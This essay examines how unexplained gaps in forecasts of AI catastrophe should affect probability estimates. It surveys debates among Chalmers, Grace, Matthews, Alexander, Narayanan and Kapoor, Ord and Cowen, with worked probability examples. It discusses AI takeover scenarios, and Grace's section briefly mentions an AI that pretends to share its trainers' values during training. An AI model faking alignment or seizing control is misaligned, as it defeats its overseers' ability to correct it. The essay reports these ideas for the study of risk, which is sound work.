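# How large unexplained gaps in AI forecasts should affect estimates of AI risk

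## What counts as an unexplained gap in an AI forecast?

Forecasters disagree enormously about the chance of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. In its essay *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on the most capable systems, puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. Others put the chance of catastrophe this century at about one in a million or less.

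All such forecasts include steps that nobody can yet describe in detail. An unexplained gap, or unexplained step, is one where the forecaster states the result, but either nobody knows how it would happen or the forecaster does not say.

Two people can agree that an AI forecast has an unexplained gap but disagree about how that gap should affect their estimate of the risk. Suppose one points out that today's systems run on human-built hardware and that nobody can explain how they would become able to overpower humanity. She concludes that the risk is one in a million. The other agrees that nobody can explain it, but says that the missing explanation doesn't prove the risk is that low.

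Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, takes something close to the second position. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he says of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade that "nobody knows how to estimate it," but that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate." His remark shows that a person can admit to knowing very little without settling on a tiny probability, though it is not an argument for 10%.

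### The chain

The usual forecast has four stages and three steps between them:

current systems → advanced AI → superintelligence → AI catastrophe

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The idea that advanced AI leads to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

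The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this argument into numbered premises in *The Singularity*: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person; and if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The numbering lets an opponent see exactly which premise to deny and what denying it would commit them to. Each premise is also qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. A reader who wants a probability has to account for these defeaters, since a war or a ban could prevent the outcome even if every premise is true.

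Chalmers's premises stop at superintelligence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlines and then criticises an argument for the step from there to catastrophe: AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals could take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power and resources. One gap she finds is that nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match human values to avoid catastrophe. The argument has to establish this even if an exact match is impossible, because people's values also differ from one another and the world survives.

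Grace uses "gap" to mean a place in an argument where she does not know the explanation. She may think that the gap can probably be filled, and somebody may already have filled it in writing she has not read. The term therefore covers both steps that specialists can explain but one reader cannot, and steps that specialists cannot explain either. The reader can resolve the first kind by reading more, and only the second kind is evidence about the state of knowledge.

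The step to catastrophe can also be divided into more stages than the other two. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace a path from a hazardous AI process to harm in the world, spread, failed intervention, civilisation-scale disaster, failed recovery and finally a permanent outcome. They hold that each transition needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not support the whole path. Human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

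A person can find one of these gaps wide and another narrow. Chalmers himself did. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Yet he thought it natural to expect that AI beyond any human would follow soon after, with a rapid step from there to superintelligence. The machine-learning researchers who answered the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) leaned the other way on speed. Their median answer was only 10% for AI becoming vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of machines outdoing human workers at every task. (The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and a low figure for two years is compatible with a high one for twenty.)

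In the discussion below MIRI's essay, one critic objects that it skips the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. He argues that if this period lasted a few years, people could study the human-level systems and use them for safety research, which would greatly change the outlook. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

Someone can doubt the last step of a forecast without doubting the earlier ones. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to assembling Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole structure. Somebody could share Xing's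 doubts and still expect advanced AI within five years, because his objection is about biology, not how fast AI improves.

The size of a gap also depends on how its endpoint is described. In the latest AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly alike, and the survey paper says the reason for the 56-year difference is unclear.

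### Unknown method, unknown yield, disputed possibility

Gaps differ in kind as well as in location. Sometimes nobody knows the method, as with Chalmers's missing algorithms, at least in 2010. He still put his credence that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", on the general grounds that the brain looks like a machine and that science has steadily improved at understanding and simulating biological machines. A person can have reasons to expect a result without knowing how it will be achieved, though how good those reasons are is a separate question.

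In other cases, people know the method but not how fast it works or how much it yields. For example, companies already use AI to speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Nobody disputes that the loop exists, but its strength is uncertain.

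Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5% improvement, which produces another 2.5%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 20%. If the first 10% instead produces a further 11%, and the pattern continues, each round adds more than the one before and progress feeds on itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models such loops by multiplying together how strongly each part responds to the part before it. Its rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the fact that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In its model,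 a system can pass the threshold for self-amplification before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification. The pace of progress alone is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold the world is on.

Finally, people may dispute whether a step is possible at all. Chalmers discusses several arguments that machines cannot match the mind. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that even if they are right about ordinary computation, the brain may still be some other kind of physical mechanism, in which case engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block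 objected instead that a perfect imitation of the brain might lack a mind, but this hardly affects a forecast of catastrophe, which depends on what a system does.

The evidence that could narrow a gap depends on the kind of gap. Researchers can measure the yield of a known method using experiments and company data. If the method is unknown, there is nothing yet to measure, so forecasters have to estimate from how often comparable problems have been solved in the past. If the dispute is about whether a step is possible at all, that doubt limits the step's probability. Someone who is 90% sure that a step is impossible can give it at most a 10% chance, however fast the field is moving.

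### From gaps to a probability

A credence is a person's confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. A base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. If a friend due for dinner at seven came late on twenty of the last hundred such evenings, the base rate of her lateness is 20%. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Knowing nothing else, the host takes 20% as his prior that she will be late.

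At ten to seven, the guest has not sent her usual message from the train. She sends no message 90% of the time when she is late and 30% of the time when she is punctual. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, meaning that silence is three times as probable if she is late as if she is on time. The host's odds that she would be late were 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a credence of about 43%. If she had been equally likely to stay silent either way, the ratio would have been 1 and his odds would not have changed.

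Now suppose the roast burns on half of the evenings when she is late. That 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The chance that she is late and the roast burns is 43% times 50%, or about 21%.

The estimate of AI risk has the same form. Write S for the arrival of superintelligence this century, C for AI catastrophe this century as a result, and read the vertical bar as "given":

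P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S)

P(S) covers the steps to advanced AI and to superintelligence, and P(C | S) covers the last step. For the product to come out at one in a million, the two factors have to balance like this:

| Chance that superintelligence arrives this century | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

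Every row contains at least one factor of one in a thousand or smaller. Someone who thinks superintelligence is as likely as not must therefore be almost certain that it would be harmless, while someone who thinks it would probably be lethal must be almost certain that it won't come.

A less extreme way to reach the same figure is to give each of the three steps a 1% chance, which multiplies out to one in a million. None of these doubts is outlandish on its own. But the chances must be conditional probabilities. The figure for superintelligence must assume that advanced AI already exists, and the figure for catastrophe must assume that superintelligence does. A critic who doubts superintelligence mainly because she doubts that advanced AI will ever arrive has counted one doubt twice.

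The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen in other ways. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that people could lose control of more limited systems if they deployed them widely enough or tied them to important decisions. Any such route adds to the total risk, so a very low estimate also requires confidence that these routes are unlikely. A critic who points only to the missing explanation of how today's systems would become superintelligent has not addressed them.

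## How do critics and defenders describe the gap?

People who argue about a missing step in an AI forecast say that nobody knows how the step would happen, that it is unlikely, that it is impossible, or that nobody can give its probability. These are different claims, but people often slip from one to another.

Suppose a jeweller wonders whether a burglar will open his safe tonight. He may have no idea how anyone would do it. He may think a burglar would probably fail. He may believe that nobody can open the safe without the key. Or he may feel that he has no grounds for any number at all. Each of these views commits him to something different:

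| Claim | What it commits a person to |
|---|---|
| Unknown: nobody knows how it would happen | No particular probability |
| Unlikely: it probably won't happen | A probability below one half, perhaps far below |
| Impossible: it can't happen | A probability of zero, if the person is certain |
| Unquantifiable: nobody can give its probability | Rejecting low numbers as well as high ones |

The jeweller can hold several of these views at once. He may think a burglary is unlikely partly because he can't see how a burglar would manage it. But if he says that nobody can estimate the probability of a burglary, he can't also tell his insurer that it's one in a million.

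### The exchange of 2015

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Most of his conversations there were about AI, though he had expected to hear about malaria nets and farm animals. When he expressed doubts, attendees often answered that even a tiny cut in the risk would do more good than reducing poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) excerpts his reply, in which he imagined a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction. He wrote that, by the attendees' logic, people should pay the wizard even if they think he is almost certainly lying.

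When Matthews compared AI risk to magic, the objection was to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, not that the forecast was impossible. The same objection would apply to raising money to deflect asteroids, even though people understand how an asteroid could hit the Earth.

The figure of 10^52 lives came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Matthews pointed out that a calculation using such a number depends on probabilities that people have made up. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which would save an expected 10^35 lives. It might instead lower the chance by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point, which would save almost nobody. He did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to know which estimate was right.

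Readers have counted the zeros in the smaller number differently, though the difference hardly matters. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave it as 10^-66 and later as 10^-67, while Matthews's own multiplication implies 10^-65. The number measures the effect of one donation to one organisation, not the chance of AI catastrophe or of any step towards it. Matthews claimed that the value of the donation was unquantifiable, not that the smaller number was right.

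Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, answered that people can rule out the smaller number. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when, within moments, a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher wins the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10^-65. Anyone who puts the chance that a donation helps prevent a catastrophe at 10^-66 therefore has to believe that this story is ten times as likely.

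This is a good argument against treating 10^-66 as an ordinary small number. It is weaker as an argument about donations, because a donation might also do harm. Matthews worried that safety research could speed up AI and so bring the danger closer. If the chance of helping and the chance of harming were nearly equal, the net effect could be much smaller than either, or negative. (It would take a remarkable coincidence for them to cancel to sixty-five decimal places.)

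The donation could still have value even if Matthews can't choose between the two numbers. If he were 99% sure of the smaller number and gave the larger one a 1% chance, the expected benefit would still be about 10^33 lives. He could accept that arithmetic and still refuse to act on it, since he meant his wizard example to discredit this kind of reasoning.

MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) denied that MIRI's case relied on such reasoning. MIRI believed that catastrophe was highly probable if nobody worked to prevent it, and said it would move on to other problems if it thought the risk very unlikely. It also clarified a remark Bostrom had made at the conference. He had told the audience that they had a "low" probability of making a difference, and Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that catastrophe was improbable. Bostrom explained afterwards that he meant the chance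 that any one listener would save the world.

The probability of an AI catastrophe can be far higher than the probability that one donation prevents it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, $10 billion of safety work would cut it to 9%, and every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $1,000 is a ten-millionth of the total, so it lowers the risk by one in a billion. Someone who hears only the last figure may conclude that the donor is worried about a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

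People at the conference did make the argument from tiny probabilities that Matthews criticised, and Ryan Carey conceded in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that this was awkward. Matthews's mistake was to treat that argument as the main case for working on AI risk.

Carey also addressed Matthews's comments on the steps themselves, which took up about a paragraph. On the step to advanced AI, Matthews doubted whether AI of the relevant kind is possible. On the step to catastrophe, he asked whether intelligence is enough to give a computer power over people, whether AI might remain a tool rather than act on its own, and what a "friendly" machine would be. Carey thought Matthews had mistaken "deep uncertainty" for deep scepticism. He replied that these doubts are reasons to be uncertain, and that uncertainty should move an estimate towards 50%, not towards zero.

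Even if a catastrophe required all four doubts to resolve badly, and each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, the probability would be about 6%. Carey doesn't show that 50% is the right starting point for any of them. A critic with a specific argument could justify a much lower figure, but listing questions isn't enough to justify one in a million.

Around the same time, a research group called the Global Priorities Project put a calculator online. The calculator, described in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, estimated the chance that one person joining the field of AI safety would avert an existential catastrophe. Users entered the total risk from highly capable AI, the eventual size of the safety community and the share of bad outcomes that doubling safety work would prevent. The creators called the method crude and hoped only that the answer would be within a few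 orders of magnitude of the truth.

One menu of probabilities for dangerous superintelligence within a century went no lower than 0.01%. Some readers found even that absurdly high and wanted to enter one in a million or less. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at about one in a million. Unlike Matthews, he was making a definite claim that the step to advanced AI is unlikely. Alexander thought this far too confident as well, given how often people are wrong about things they call nearly certain.

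The readers' complaint about the answer options was fair, because leaving an answer off a form is no argument against it. Their number, one in a million, is also some sixty orders of magnitude larger than the 10^-66 in Matthews's article and describes a different event, so someone could find the smaller number ridiculous and still defend the larger one.

Eleven years later, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He had also been biased against anything that sounded like "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart a person took too many leaps of imagination.

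So in 2015 Matthews had treated a step that he couldn't picture, and that few institutions were discussing, as one he could largely dismiss. He now gives more weight to the people who expected rapid progress. But his concession is mostly about the importance and pace of AI, and he notes that those people disagree among themselves about its dangers. (He now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.)

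### Too far away to tell

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, interviewed researchers in 2017 while deciding how seriously to take superintelligence, and found that a different kind of doubt was common among them. He wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) that most machine-learning researchers seemed to think artificial general intelligence (roughly what this discussion calls advanced AI) was too far away for anyone to tell what it would be like. They concluded that nobody could yet do useful work on making it safe.

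This is a claim that the step to advanced AI is unknown. As with Chalmers's missing algorithms, a person can make this claim and still expect the step to happen, and even to be very dangerous.

Kaufman found that the practical disagreement depended largely on whether advanced AI would resemble the systems of 2017. Researchers who expected a resemblance thought that making those systems safer would help later. Those who expected something quite different saw little reason to think the work would still apply. A third group, associated with MIRI, also thought current systems were a poor guide, but wanted to start on the underlying theory of intelligence and decision-making right away. The last two groups could agree on how much was unknown and still disagree about whether to begin.

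According to Kaufman's *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, worried that the deductions in that theoretical work were consistent with one another but untested against the world. He argued that the work probably wasn't making progress, since nobody could tell whether it was.

Littman moved from "unknown" to "unlikely", though he was discussing the research rather than the danger. His inference is reasonable if theories that nobody can test usually turn out to be useless. A similar argument about the step to superintelligence would need a different base rate, which can't be taken from the record of untested theories.

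Kaufman met some people who thought AI was overwhelmingly likely to go badly and others who were just as sure it would go well. He still thought advanced AI was "pretty far" off and remained unsure whether the risk should be a high priority. He noticed that many of the proposed precautions made sense across a wide range of estimates, as long as people agreed that catastrophe was likely enough to be worth preventing.

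The physicist David Deutsch gave a more specific account in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, arguing that general intelligence depends on the ability to create new explanations and that nobody has a theory of how this ability works. In his view, improving existing programs would not produce general intelligence without such a theory.

Deutsch argued that the laws of physics guarantee that a computer could do whatever a brain does. He also allowed that a single idea might be all that is missing, although it would have to be an exceptionally good one. He claims that the step needed to reach advanced AI is unknown and that current methods are unlikely to achieve it. This claim is little help in predicting when somebody will have the idea. It also depends on whether systems can acquire the ability to create explanations without their makers having a theory of that ability, as humans presumably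 did through evolution.

### Normal technology and speculative risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt the later steps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they describe a world with AI "far more advanced than it is today", so they don't argue that progress is about to stop. They expect AI to spread slowly through areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and expect people to keep control of it through measures such as audits and monitoring. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within about two to ten years, published a long reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

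The reply attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", but the passages it quotes are more modest. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence isn't defined clearly enough to compare species on a single scale, and they prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. They also predict that AI will far outdo people at relatively few real-world tasks, because in many areas chance limits what anyone can achieve and people are already close to that limit. Their examples are forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They mostly argue that the step to superintelligence is unlikely and object to how people describe it, and they allow that self-improvement in AI methods may be possible.

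The AI Futures Project sees no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the human level. In every field, exceptional people surpass earlier ones, and better tools raise performance further. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to identify people with unusual forecasting skill, and websites later began combining many forecasts. Forecasting improved as a result, so it would have been wrong to claim in 1980 that professional pundits had reached the limit.

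A commenter below the reply agrees with its overall view but objects that runners keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins, so a history of improvement is compatible with a ceiling not far above today's best. He thinks the AI Futures Project should instead show that AI differs from athletics, for example because engineers can keep adding computing power long after muscles have reached their limit. The project concedes in a footnote that the limits of forecasting could be anywhere, including where people are now. Neither side has shown where the ceiling is, and they disagree about what to assume in the meantime.

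On the step to catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk from AI with harmful goals "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability reflects how unpredictable events are and more observation wouldn't settle it. They also hold that nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to AI catastrophe, so they are claiming that the probability of this step can't be quantified, not that it is low.

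The AI Futures Project doubts the distinction between AI and nuclear war, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. Hidden facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of that question. The project grants that AI is the harder case, but considers the difference one of degree.

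Even if the distinction is sound, a risk isn't small just because it may turn out to be zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assumptions behind the danger are true, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are and none otherwise. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 2%, even though further research would most likely show that there was no danger. Similarly, before the later measurements of the asteroid YR4, there was some chance of an impact, even though those measurements would most likely rule it out.

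The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as a reason to act as if AI were certainly safe. It illustrates the danger with the early days of Covid-19, when the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated from the virus's rapid growth and another that expected things to stay roughly normal, even if it couldn't say exactly why. The unexplained step in that case was on the reassuring side. The project admits that somebody could instead pick scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

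The accusation goes further than the quoted text. The project itself says that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" at that point and that it is interpreting them. Elsewhere they propose making society more resilient to unexpected developments, which would be unnecessary if AI were certain to be safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor in turn describe the other side in ways it rejects. They contrast gradual automation of research with a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project answers that its forecast has no such moment, only continuous and very fast growth. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that attempts to contain superintelligence by restricting open-source AI would concentrate the market. The project calls this a straw man, since it doesn't propose to ban open-source models while leaving the big companies alone.

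The two camps are much closer on policy. Both want AI companies to be more transparent and report incidents, governments to protect whistleblowers, and countries to cooperate. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as roughly "75% allies".

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord also calls the case for AI risk speculative, more so than for any other major risk he covers. He still gives AI about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, higher than any other single risk, compared with about one in a million for asteroids and comets.

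Ord uses "speculative" to mean that the evidence for the danger is thin compared with the evidence about asteroids. He thinks a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one. His estimate starts from the view, which he attributes to experts as a group, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He adds that nobody should be shocked if such systems went on to take over humanity's future. His one in ten estimate for catastrophe therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems are built. Most of the disagreement is about that one in five figure. Ord's argument makes a takeover seem possible but doesn't show why the chance should be one in five rather than one in fifty.

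### Holes in the case for worry

Grace, who takes the danger seriously, gives the longest list of gaps. Most of them are in the step from superintelligence to catastrophe, and she usually objects that the argument depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

The argument assumes, for instance, that capable AI will pursue its goals relentlessly. Grace replies that a system can reliably tidy a house by following many simple rules, without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidy. Companies may prefer such systems, since a machine that would do anything to reach its goal is dangerous to its owner too. There is pressure towards more single-minded systems, but nobody knows how strong it is or how single-minded a system would have to be to cause a disaster.

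She also questions how badly an AI's values would go wrong. According to an old argument, leaving out one part of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face and forgetting the nose, which a child drawing from memory may do but AI trained on many photographs hardly ever does. She admits an important exception, that a system might understand that people are training it and only pretend to share their values. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

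Another objection is that humans owe most of their power to knowledge they have accumulated and shared, so a machine somewhat smarter than any one person wouldn't automatically match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted scientists. This objection applies to a single machine quickly taking over, but it is weaker against millions of machines working together. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

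On the step to superintelligence, she notes that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she asks how much room there is above human performance. She guesses "a lot", though she doesn't consider it obvious.

Grace's broadest objection is that much of the argument also seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, they can do things no individual can, and they seek power, yet few people expect them to end the world. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent enough to be that dangerous. She accepts that such differences may matter, but says the argument then has to include them.

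After describing each gap, Grace sketches a world in which the missing piece turns out to be harmless. In one, superintelligent systems work to increase Amazon's market share, people buy far too much, and killing everyone is never the best strategy. These sketches show that a good outcome is consistent with what people know, but they don't show that it is likely, just as a vivid story about a takeover doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

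Grace concludes that enough of these uncertainties might resolve dangerously for the risk to be a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her list therefore counts against estimates as high as MIRI's. It would support an estimate of one in a million only if someone also showed that at least one of the gaps is almost certain to resolve safely.

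## Is a step unlikely because nobody knows how it would happen?

Grace takes the gaps one at a time and asks how each might resolve. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should distrust this way of reasoning. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so people should not be very impressed by forecasts of catastrophe.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

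Cowen is sure that AI will be important. He writes that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. He expects this change to panic many people and cause great upheavals in their fortunes. Two years later, in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) still wrote that AI could bring both unprecedented flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person. Cowen is agnostic mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists, which is the last step in the chain.

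Cowen's evidence comes from history. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the printing press would do. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and helped bring about religious wars. Cowen says much the same of fire and fossil fuels. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but no one is good at predicting the medium or long term. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". On this view, AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

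He also explains why thoughtful people become alarmed anyway. It is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated new society would work. So the longer people reason about an open-ended future, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real.

Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. With AI, he thinks, they at least get benefits in return, including help with other threats to humanity's survival and a longer American lead over China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He also supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has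 funded some of it.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander also thought that people would probably survive, since he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He thought people had made the same mistake about timing when they treated powerful AI as far away because they had no idea how soon it would arrive.

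Alexander said he had trouble working out what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three.

Cowen may be starting from a base rate, reasoning that hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so it would take a strong argument to show that AI will, and that nobody can have a strong argument about something so uncertain. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but it would be strange to conclude that it was harmless. There are no earlier starships or superintelligences from which to take a base rate, and the rate from a broader reference class depends on which class is chosen. Past inventions suggest a rate near 0%, while cases of one human-like species giving rise to a cleverer one suggest, according to Alexander, a rate near 100%.

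The starship shows that a low base rate doesn't automatically carry over to something new, but not that the new thing is dangerous. Cowen could say that AI is a technology like fire and the printing press, which people have learned to live with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly all other technology, but says that AI would be more than a tool because it could exceed human intelligence and pursue its own goals. Even people who agree to reason from history can disagree about which part of it is relevant. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts Cowen's request for historical reasoning but compares AI with weapons instead. On that comparison, America has to stay ahead of China and be able to control what it builds.

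Alexander's next guess is that Cowen is counting possible futures, so that if people die in only one of a hundred, the risk is 1%. Futures can't be counted this way because they aren't equally likely, since some are far more detailed than others and some are far more plausible. The same method would also make the starship seem safe. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium, convert everyone to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might be long dead. Someone who thought of a hundred such stories would put the risk at about 1%, and doubling the number of stories would halve the estimate.

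Another problem is that many individually unlikely scenarios can add up to a likely catastrophe. Any particular five-card poker hand has a chance of about one in 2.6 million, yet about half of all hands contain at least two cards of the same rank. Similarly, Cowen could be right that every specific AI scenario is improbable, and the scenarios that end in catastrophe could still have a total probability of 1%, 30% or 90%.

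Mowshowitz expects an AI that is smarter and faster than people, and able to copy itself, to take control of the future, and he thinks most of the ways this could happen would be disastrous. He thinks the details may all be wrong without changing that result. He questions Cowen's use of history on similar grounds. Nobody could have predicted fire's effects in detail, but somebody might reasonably have guessed that humans would use it to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need.

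This is a good reply to the claim that a forecast of catastrophe must rest on one elaborate story. Mowshowitz's own claim still has several parts, though. Someone has to give the AI a goal, the best way to achieve that goal has to involve taking control, and the AI has to be capable of doing it. These are among the points where Grace finds gaps. (His guess about fire also has the advantage of hindsight.)

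Alexander finally considers whether Cowen treats anything unproven as impossible. He compares this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors found that nobody had studied whether the new virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could. Many listeners took this to mean that the virus didn't spread. Alexander agrees that a drug with no evidence behind it probably doesn't cure cancer, but his reason is that most substances don't. Without a base rate like that, he can't decide what to believe from a lack of proof.

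Philosophers of religion have a similar dispute. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Graham Oppy describes a principle, accepted by some atheists, that a person with no positive evidence that something exists must believe it doesn't. Strong agnostics reject this principle. They think there is no good evidence for God's existence, but conclude only that people should suspend judgment. If Cowen is an agnostic about AI in this sense, he should not call a catastrophe either likely or unlikely.

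Cowen probably does not hold this third view. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) passes on his host's summary that the people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. Someone can demand that those people supply the argument and still think the risk is above zero.

### What Cowen could answer

Cowen did write a reply. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 270*, the two then disagreed partly about whether Alexander had understood the original essay.

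Cowen's best defence begins with his remark about pessimism. If people who think about the future for long enough tend to become convinced of disaster whether or not it is coming, their conviction is weak evidence. Suppose someone has a prior of 5% for AI catastrophe. He thinks there is a 90% chance that clever people would produce persuasive arguments for expecting it if the danger were real, and an 80% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so hearing such arguments should raise his credence only to about 5.6%.

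This is a reasonable argument for staying close to one's prior, but it doesn't determine what that prior should be. Someone who started at 30% would have just as little reason to change their estimate. It also applies only to arguments that people would find persuasive whether or not the conclusion were true. If researchers can check one of an argument's premises, the result may be much stronger evidence than the fact that clever people believe the conclusion.

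Cowen could also reply that he never said everything would be fine. He argues for going ahead on the grounds that there is no stable world to preserve, and someone who believes that could favor going ahead even while unsure whether AI will be safe. Alexander quotes neither that argument nor the passage on radical agnosticism.

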